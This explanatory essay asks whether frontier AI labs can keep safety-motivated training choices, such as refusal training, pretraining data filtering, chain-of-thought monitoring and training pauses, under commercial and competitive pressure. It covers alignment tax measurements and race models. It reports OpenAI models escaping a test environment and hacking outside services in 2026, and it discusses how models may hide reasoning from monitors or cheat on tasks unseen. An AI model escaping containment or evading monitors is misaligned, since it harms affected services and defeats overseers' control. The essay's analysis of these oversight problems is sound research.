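# Whether frontier AI labs can sustain safety-motivated training choices under commercial and competitive pressure

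## What counts as a safety-motivated training choice

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These labs sometimes train a model in a way that takes more time or computing power, or reduces revenue, because they think the result will be safer. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether labs can keep making these choices when rivals do not and investors want growth. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the dispute intensified on 12 September 2026. Leading figures at Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development. By that night, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If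 they did not, Sacks wrote, people would know the talk was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the firms they are supposed to restrain.

### How a lab makes a frontier model

A model of this kind is a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and training means adjusting them until the network's output improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages, which overlap in practice. A lab first collects and cleans a very large set of examples from across the internet. In the next stage, pretraining, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, typically predicting the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm corrects the weights after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base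 model" has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet reliably follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Part of it continues the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The rest is largely reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that earns a higher score. The score may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

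Recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Labs use RL to improve it because models that work through intermediate steps do better at mathematics, programming and science. The chain of thought is also useful for safety because staff, or a second model, can read it for signs of deception or of an attempt to get round a restriction.

Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. They then combine the model with other software, such as input and output filters, and release it as an online service or as weights that anyone can download. A lab's staff often run a model before any customer does, so a capable enough model can do damage while it is still in training. Several of the choices below make sense only because of this risk.

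### The definition and its borders

A safety-motivated training choice is a decision about what to train a model on, or how or when to train it, that a lab makes to reduce harm and not only to improve the product. The lab can add something to the training, leave something out, or slow it down.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is an addition. Broadly, trainers give the model such requests, many of them disguised, and reward it for declining. This training can raise refusal rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

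A safety-motivated choice can be to leave something out, such as dangerous text from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on a corpus from which they had removed material on potentially weapon-related biology. About nine in ten documents passed a keyword check without further review, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of the rest. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the removed kind of text did not fully undo the filtering, while safeguards that the team added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also far smaller than frontier models.

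In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the corpus and also interleaved ordinary pretraining with steps that push the model away from the unwanted subject, using medical text as a stand-in. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model when both methods were used as when the corpus was only filtered.

A lab can also choose not to reward a model for how its chain of thought looks. If the RL score depends on this, training will favour reasoning that looks harmless, whether or not the behaviour is harmless, and anyone who reads the reasoning to catch bad behaviour may learn nothing from it. A lab that scores only answers and actions gives up an easy way to tidy the reasoning but keeps a record it can inspect.

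Slowing down can mean anything from leaving more time between training runs to stopping entirely. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and held back its largest planned run for longer.

Labs also make safety decisions that fall outside the definition, such as when to release a finished model and to whom. OpenAI, for example, first gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, which restricted access to a model that already existed. The distinction matters for competition because a lab that withholds a model can still use it in-house, including for research on the next one, while a lab that delays training does not yet have the model to use.

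Decisions about permitted use are another separate category, because they govern what customers may do with a model and don't change how it is trained. For example, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The refusal was expensive, but Anthropic has maintained it through months of litigation.

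Of the related categories, security is the hardest to separate from safety-motivated training choices. After its models broke into outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI put stronger barriers between its research computers and the internet. The barriers are security measures, but delaying a training run until they are in place counts as a training choice because it is a decision about when to train. A rule that no run may proceed without monitoring software also counts, although the software itself is a safeguard around the training.

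### Three hard cases

The words "not only to improve the product" are the hardest part to apply, because labs usually have more than one motive and outsiders cannot observe them. A workable test is whether the lab would have gone as far if it had cared only about the product.

Refusal training often serves customers too. A bank with a public chatbot does not want it explaining how to write malware, and would choose a model that declines over one that complies. Refusal training is ordinary product work up to the level that paying customers want, and becomes safety-motivated beyond it. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards, which include trained refusals, to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Some customers also want what a lab is trying to prevent. Anthropic estimated in its prospectus for investors that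 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Not all of that revenue would disappear if the models refused more, but the figure shows that misuse brings in money and that refusing it means losing some.

When a lab pauses training after a security breach, only what goes beyond the emergency stop counts as a safety-motivated choice, because any firm would shut down the affected machines, whatever it thought about AI risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked OpenAI's pause to the July incident, in which the company's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Part of that pause qualifies, because OpenAI kept its largest run on hold after smaller work had resumed, and it asked for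 more evidence that its models behave as intended, which repairing a breach does not require.

The third case is a delay that also helps the lab's marketing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. That warning also serves as advertising to companies shopping for security software, and OpenAI sells cybersecurity products. The announcement alone is therefore weak evidence that safety motivated the delay. A delay is better evidence when the lab gives up something that publicity would not make up for, and when it states in advance a condition for resuming that outsiders can later hold it to.

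The order in which reasons appear can also help show whether safety motivated a choice. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering postponing its stock market listing to 2027 to hold out for a higher valuation. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing a listing is not a training choice, but this case shows how a safety reason can appear after a financial one and replace it in public, and the same could happen with a training run.

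### The commercial setting

The two leading independent labs are in different financial positions. OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualized revenue (recent income projected over a year) of about $50 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and a fifth below what the company had hoped for. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, with an operating loss of $693 million. Its net loss for the same period was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, according to Nolan. Its revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026),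 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic has since gone public, raising a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX, which owns a rival lab, had raised $75 billion in June. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been listed for many years. OpenAI has not yet listed, but its finance chief told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

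### The argument from competition

Pressure of this kind is the starting point for a pessimistic prediction, the argument from competition:

1. Some safety-motivated training choices are costly to the lab that makes them.
2. They cost more when rivals do not make them.
3. Neither the lab's promises nor anyone able to enforce them outweighs that cost.

So labs will drop these choices when rivals who do not share the cost come close.

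Safety measures vary widely in how much they demand of a lab. The data filter that O'Brien and colleagues built used less than 1% of the computation that went into training, so a competitor would gain little by skipping it. By contrast, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, and said that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for all the capability, computing power, time or revenue that a lab gives up for safety.

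In the essay that set off the events of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, those projects pull ahead. The same reasoning applies to two rival companies in the same city. Mowshowitz, a close reader of the labs' documents, concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow its research only if the rest of the industry does.

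The premise about promises and enforcement is the most open to dispute. In its favour, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. The commitment had been part of its frontier safety framework, a document in which a lab states which dangers it tests for and how it will respond. Outside enforcement is also limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as still largely voluntary, with only a few legal regimes starting to require parts of it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China.

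A lab can have reasons to maintain safety-motivated choices beyond law and formal promises. Anthropic warned investors that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they came to think the company was failing it. For a firm whose main asset is its researchers, that risk is a real reason not to give in to commercial pressure. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before acting on safety.

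The argument is more plausible and more useful as a claim about what labs tend to do than as a law without exceptions, which a single lab could refute. It also applies only when rivals are close. A lab that keeps an expensive safeguard while holding a two-year lead has not yet faced the situation the argument describes.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions, which follow the steps of the argument, decide what a given episode is worth as evidence:

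1. Was the choice costly?
2. Did rivals fail to match it?
3. Was the lab free to drop it?
4. Did it last until the lab had met its own stated condition?

A case where the answer to all four questions is yes is evidence against the argument, and it is strongest if rivals were close at the time. A costly, unmatched and optional choice that was dropped early, as competitors drew near, is evidence for the argument. Other combinations are weaker evidence about competition. Any firm will keep a choice that costs it little, and if rivals adopted the same safeguard, its survival is evidence about shared restraint, which the argument does not rule out.

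Keeping a training choice counts as restraint only if the lab is legally and technically able to drop it. A lab complying with a court order or a statute is not exercising restraint, however costly compliance is. Most training choices are technically easier to undo than they look. Even data filtering, which seems permanent once pretraining is over, can be reversed by the lab itself. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a developer could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently, while an outside attacker would still need substantial resources to do so.

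Asking whether a lab met its own condition before ending a pause avoids treating a scheduled end as a broken promise, or a long pause as a kept promise when the lab resumed before doing what it had said it would do. OpenAI appears to have met its condition when it restarted its large RL run on 28 August 2026, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, although it both wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them. A lab that loosens its condition before meeting it fails this test. Some labs never state a condition, so their choices can be judged only by how long they lasted and what competitors were doing when they ended.

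## What these choices cost a lab

The argument from competition assumes that some safety-motivated training choices put a lab at a disadvantage compared with the less safe alternative. Researchers call this disadvantage the alignment tax or safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to build the unsafe version, to a maximum tax, where making a system safe means losing all of its performance. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, Paul Christiano distinguished between getting developers to accept the tax and reducing it through technical work. Most of the published measurements come from people trying to reduce it.

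### The parts of the tax

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, split the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs (staff time, computing power, payments to people who rate answers) and delayed release. These often reduce revenue, but a lab can also lose revenue without them, when a model is as capable as before but refuses to do something people would pay for.

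A lab can often exchange one kind of cost for another. Leike suggested measuring lost performance by the extra computing power a safer model needs to get back to the original score. If it gets there by attempting every task twice and keeping the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on one task in ten and a single attempt on the rest, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which also counts the attempt that the less safe model would have made.)

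A single figure for competitiveness can hide large differences between performance, cost and development time. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates value learning (training advanced AI systems to have human values) as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but slow to get working.

The tax a lab can accept depends on who uses the model. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to another supplier. A lab can accept a much higher tax when it uses the model for its own safety research. If using AI systems for that research would cost 1% of what the next model costs to develop, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

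### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

OpenAI published an early set of measurements with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and continued whatever text it received. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired contractors had written. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to give answers that the second model scored highly.

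People preferred the result, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. The team recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining back in. Each update towards a higher score also trained the model to predict some of GPT-3's original training text, with eight such examples for every RL attempt. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest models. Each cell shows the score without worked examples in the prompt, then the score with a few.

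| Test | GPT-3 | After RL | After RL with pretraining mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

Mixing closed most of the gap when the prompt included examples, but without them the DROP score stayed at little more than half of GPT-3's. The team also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model, but even 100 times the usual penalty did not repair the loss on the smallest InstructGPT model.

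Mixing doubled the training time of the RL stage, but the capability it recovered was worth the extra computing power. The RL run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Staff time was a larger expense. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The process took about nine months the first time, and OpenAI later cut it to three by reusing data and code. Leike warned against projecting that trend forward, because the same techniques will stop working on models whose answers people struggle to judge.

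### What safety training does to reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a much larger tax on models that reason at length before they answer. They started with s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that another team had already trained to reason, and trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. In one version, each example paired a harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal. In the other, the examples came from the SafeChain dataset and had a long chain of thought before the refusal.

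Training the model to reason raised its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it also raised the share of harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts from 16.7% to 60.4%. Further training on short refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%, below its level before the reasoning training. Training on the SafeChain examples instead left accuracy at 56.3% and harmful answers at 30.8%. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain training lowered the science score by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers. The safety training needed little computing power, with the short refusals taking ten minutes on eight chips.

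*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the loss in reasoning ability to the source of the safety examples. These usually come from a different model, and learning to imitate them pulls the trained model away from its own way of reasoning. The team had a 7-billion-parameter model reword each example before they trained it in the usual way. Its average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with the original short refusals, but only to 48.7% with the reworded ones. Its safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the originals and to 96.3% with the reworded set. On another set, whose examples were more carefully reasoned, rewording recovered just 3.4 points of accuracy. The team also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, so some of the measured loss may come from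 training far longer than necessary.

A more recent method is meant to remove the tax altogether. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as the drop in a model's average score on ordinary reasoning tasks after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. At each training step, their algorithm works out two adjustments to the weights: *s*, which would improve safety, and *r*, which would improve reasoning. The product *s·r* is negative when the adjustments pull against each other. In that case the algorithm replaces *s* with

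*s′ = s − (s·r / r·r) r*

which strips out the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. If *s·r* is zero or positive, *s* stays as it was. This guarantees no harm to reasoning only to a first approximation, for small steps. Where the conflict is severe, the formula also strips out much of the safety training, so the team favours reasoning examples that clash with it least.

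Sun and colleagues report that their method improves safety and reduces needless refusals without any loss of general reasoning, on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. An earlier review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), had concluded that the remedies available then still left a slight loss of reasoning ability. However, the new method requires a lab to train on reasoning and safety material together and to use a second strong model to grade each response on four criteria.

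The steep losses in the earlier experiments probably overstate what a frontier lab would lose. The researchers added safety training to small, finished models using a narrow set of examples, whereas a frontier lab can mix it into the rest of post-training. There is also some evidence against a fixed trade-off between safety and capability. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 models, found that the three safest were all reasoning models. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training, but it does show that a model can have both strong reasoning and strong safeguards.

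### Filtering the pretraining data

Removing dangerous material before pretraining costs much less. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter for weapon-related biology. Its keyword check runs on ordinary processors, and the classifier that rechecks flagged documents used 0.83% of the compute used for training. A full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips. To build the classifier, the team also had to assemble about 198,000 labelled documents, some of which needed expert judgement, but a lab can reuse that work.

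The percentage should fall as models grow, because the classifier uses the same amount of compute on a document regardless of model size, while training on that document takes more compute for a larger model. The models in this experiment had 6.9 billion parameters. For a model ten times larger, trained on the same text, the classifier's share would be below 0.1%.

Losing the text itself did little measurable harm, even in the strictest version, where the team removed every document the keywords caught, or 8.42% of pretraining documents. The team repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same total of 550 billion tokens. Ouyang and colleagues, however, cite an earlier filter, tried by Ngo and others in 2021, that reduced harmful output but made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

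The finding of no loss covers only abilities unrelated to the filtered subject. The test that O'Brien and colleagues used for dangerous knowledge asks about viral vectors and reverse genetics, which people developing vaccines and gene therapies also need to understand. A lab with many customers in biology would therefore lose something that general tests do not measure. It could train the missing material into a separate version for approved customers, but it would then have more development work and a second model to guard. A lab that sells mainly to programmers and office workers would lose almost nothing.

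### Leaving the chain of thought alone

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring its actions and answers alone, which is why labs want to keep the chain of thought readable. Leaving the chain of thought out of the RL score takes no extra computing power, but the lab gives up a convenient way to correct the model. If a model writes out a plan to cheat on a task, the quickest response is to penalise the plan. A lab that rules this out has to build tests that catch the cheating in the model's actions, and some cheating will get past them.

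Keeping a model's written reasoning out of safety training also gives up some of the best remedies for the safety tax. Three of the four grades in Sun and colleagues' method depend partly or wholly on that reasoning: whether it examines the safety of the request, whether it contains harmful material, and whether it agrees with the answer. A lab that will not score reasoning cannot use the method as designed. The safety examples in the Huang and Xie experiments also contain reasoning for the model to imitate. One safety-motivated choice can therefore make the safety tax from another harder to reduce.

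Rewards are only one of the things that affect how useful a model's chain of thought is to a monitor. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues called this usefulness fragile and urged developers to consider how their other decisions would affect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests what those decisions might be. The team tracked how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, and RL and training on text generated by other models could increase control over written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the team concluded that smarter models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

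If that is right, a lab that wanted to fully protect the chain of thought might have to turn down a better architecture, or use less RL and less model-written data. These are among the main ways to make a model more capable, so the lab would give up far more than it would by leaving one term out of a score. The sacrifice may also grow over time. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's own testing.

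A lab can recover some of the loss by using more computing power. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers tested how well one model could spot another's misbehaviour at different levels of reasoning effort. Longer, more detailed reasoning made models easier to supervise, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Publishes Framework Showing Chain‑of‑Thought Monitoring Bests Output‑Only Oversight*, but it also makes every answer more expensive to produce.

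### The 20% monitoring figure

The monitoring overhead that OpenAI reported in August 2026 was roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, not of the company's total compute. Inference compute is the computing power used to run models rather than train them. If a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for inference that it monitors, the overhead is 20% of 30, or 6 units, which is 6% of its total. If the lab cannot get more chips, its other work has to shrink from 70 units to 64.

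eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* read the estimate as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Even a cluster that did nothing except run models and monitor them would spend only a sixth of its capacity on monitoring, because 20 units of overhead on 100 units of inference make 120 in all.

How much OpenAI spends on monitoring overall depends on how much it monitors. It monitors all RL training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool-using inference with Astra. RL needs a lot of inference because a model has to attempt each task before an algorithm can score the attempt. In the example above, a lab that doubled its monitored inference to 60 units would spend 12 units on monitoring.

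OpenAI says that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. This may be because of how the system handles suspicious activity. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power the further a case goes. The system also takes staff time. A likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts three teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

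Customers do not pay directly for OpenAI's new safety monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson described it as a cost of internal research. The monitoring therefore uses chips that could otherwise run the experiments that lead to the next model.

### Delay and lost sales

When a lab delays a training run, much of the cost depends on how it uses the freed chips in the meantime. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that when OpenAI moved Astra into stricter security environments in August 2026, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within a week, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase would have fully offset the fall only if the other models had previously been using about 3.4 times as many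 chips as Astra-class models.

A lab can earn money from chips it takes off research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI progress by moving computing power away from work on new capabilities. In its illustrative example, the share of a lab's compute used for that work drops from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. A lab that slowed down this way could even increase its revenue for a while, if customers wanted that much more of its existing models.

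The larger loss is usually the revenue the delayed model would have earned. If a lab has annual revenue of $50 billion, about OpenAI's level, and its next model would add 10%, each week of delay costs about $96 million in sales. The 10% is an assumption, and the true figure depends heavily on whether a rival releases something comparable first.

Safeguards can also lose customers even when they don't delay a product. Leike writes that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, and that two competitors with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, found more users. He notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not have been the cause. There is little direct evidence on lost sales. One of the few published figures, Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from customers who broke its rules,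 measures revenue at risk rather than revenue lost.

### When the tax is negative

Safety training sometimes makes the product better. Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained invented facts 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the kinds of request their customers made, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training a larger model. Leike guessed that most customers would prefer InstructGPT even if OpenAI used much more computing power to run GPT-3.

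Most of this benefit came from teaching the model to do what people asked, which is only partly a matter of safety. On an automatic scale of toxicity from 0 to 1, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.196 when the prompt asked for respectful text, compared with 0.233 for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 scored 0.285. Training the model to follow instructions had also made it better at following harmful ones. Training for approval can even work against safety, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

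### Which choices are expensive

Some safety-motivated training choices pay for themselves, so a lab with no interest in safety would make them too. These include training a model to follow instructions, to make up fewer facts, and to refuse requests that ordinary customers would be embarrassed to see it answer.

Filtering a narrow subject out of the pretraining data is a small burden for a lab. So is refusal training, if the lab chooses the examples carefully and mixes in other material. Much of the burden is one-time work that barely grows with the size of the model, so it is lighter for a large lab than for a small one. Leaving the chain of thought out of the RL score is also a small burden, as long as the lab has other ways to correct bad behaviour.

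The choices that burden a lab heavily are the ones whose demands keep growing with its activity or ambitions. Monitoring is a modest burden when it covers a few risky runs and a heavy one when it covers most of a lab's inference. Strict isolation of research computers slows every experiment run on them. Refusing requests that customers would pay for loses sales for as long as the refusal lasts, and turning down an architecture because it hides a model's reasoning could mean accepting a weaker model. Holding back the largest training run may be the heaviest burden of all, but its size is also the least certain because it depends on what competitors do in the meantime.

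## Why a rival's progress makes restraint more expensive

The argument from competition also assumes that a safety-motivated choice hurts a lab more when its rivals don't make the same choice. How much more a delay hurts depends on how far ahead the lab is and how much being first is worth.

### The same delay with a long lead and a short one

Suppose Lab A has a model ready to sell and is considering four more weeks of safety training. It expects to sell the model for 30 weeks, until a newer generation replaces it. The model brings in $100 million a week while no other model matches it, and $50 million a week once Lab B releases a comparable one. Some customers sign long contracts, worth another $600 million, with whichever lab releases first. The extra training would cut the chance of an accident costing Lab A $10 billion from 7% to 1%, which saves $600 million on average. Lab B does not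 delay. These figures are invented, and the table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| | Lab B is 26 weeks behind | Lab B is 2 weeks behind |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's revenue if it releases at once | 3,400 | 2,200 |
| Lab A's revenue if it waits four weeks | 3,000 | 1,300 |
| Cost of waiting | 400 | 900 |
| Average saving from fewer accidents | 600 | 600 |
| Net effect of waiting | +200 | −300 |

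If Lab A delays a release by four weeks for safety reasons, it loses four weeks of sales. It still wins the contracts if it has a long lead over Lab B, but if the lead is short, Lab B gets to market first and takes them.

The contracts account for the whole difference. Without them, waiting would cost $400 million with the long lead and $300 million with the short one, because Lab A was about to share the market anyway. A close rival therefore makes a delay more expensive only if there is a reward for being first. The cost also depends on whether the rival waits. If Lab B also took four extra weeks, Lab A would keep its two-week lead, and waiting would cost it $200 million.

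### A model in which only the winner counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which the first team to build a very powerful AI gets everything. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

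In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e = 0* the team does not care who wins, and at *e = 1* it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. The maximum *μ* reflects how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is large, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

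Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s·e* to it, so it gains *ε·s·e/μ*. However, it would have won anyway with probability *1/n*, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε/n*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s = μ / (e·n)*

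or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is *1 − s*.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses

*s(x) = x / (e·n − e + 1)*

again with a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risk. Writing *k* for *e·n − e + 1*, the probability of disaster is *1 − n·μ / ((n + 1)·k)* when *μ* is below *k*, and *kⁿ / ((n + 1)·μⁿ)* otherwise.

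When every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the team in second place, *Δ*. The second team could match the leader's score by cutting its own safety to *s − Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it then won, its expected payoff would be *s − Δ*. If it let the leader win, it would expect *(1 − e)·s*. It has no reason to cut corners as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

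*s = Δ / e*

so this is the level the leader chooses, up to a maximum of 1. Here the leader's safety shrinks in proportion to its lead. At full enmity, a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance. Averaged over all possible leads, the probability of disaster is *1 − μ / (e·(n + 1))* when *μ* is below *e*. For larger *μ*, the formula has an extra term, *(μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e·(n + 1)·μⁿ)*.

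The table shows the probability of disaster that these formulas give when *μ* is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take chances.

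The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell when cutting corners would benefit it. But publishing every team's capability is sometimes safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams and both *μ* and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% with private.

*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) models a race in which states that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Public information is less risky than private information unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. A state that overestimates its rival may also invest too much in capability. For AI labs, this means published test scores could ease or intensify a race,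 depending on how close the scores are.

### How close the labs are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

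A two-week pause, like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, would use up about 15% of a 93-day lead if it delayed the next release by the full two weeks. The delay may be shorter if other work continues. A lab that far ahead could pause once, and probably a few more times, without losing its lead.

The lag of open-weight models is only a rough guide to how soon a follower will catch up. It grows daily until the next open-weight release, then drops suddenly. The estimate also depends on the test used. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones.

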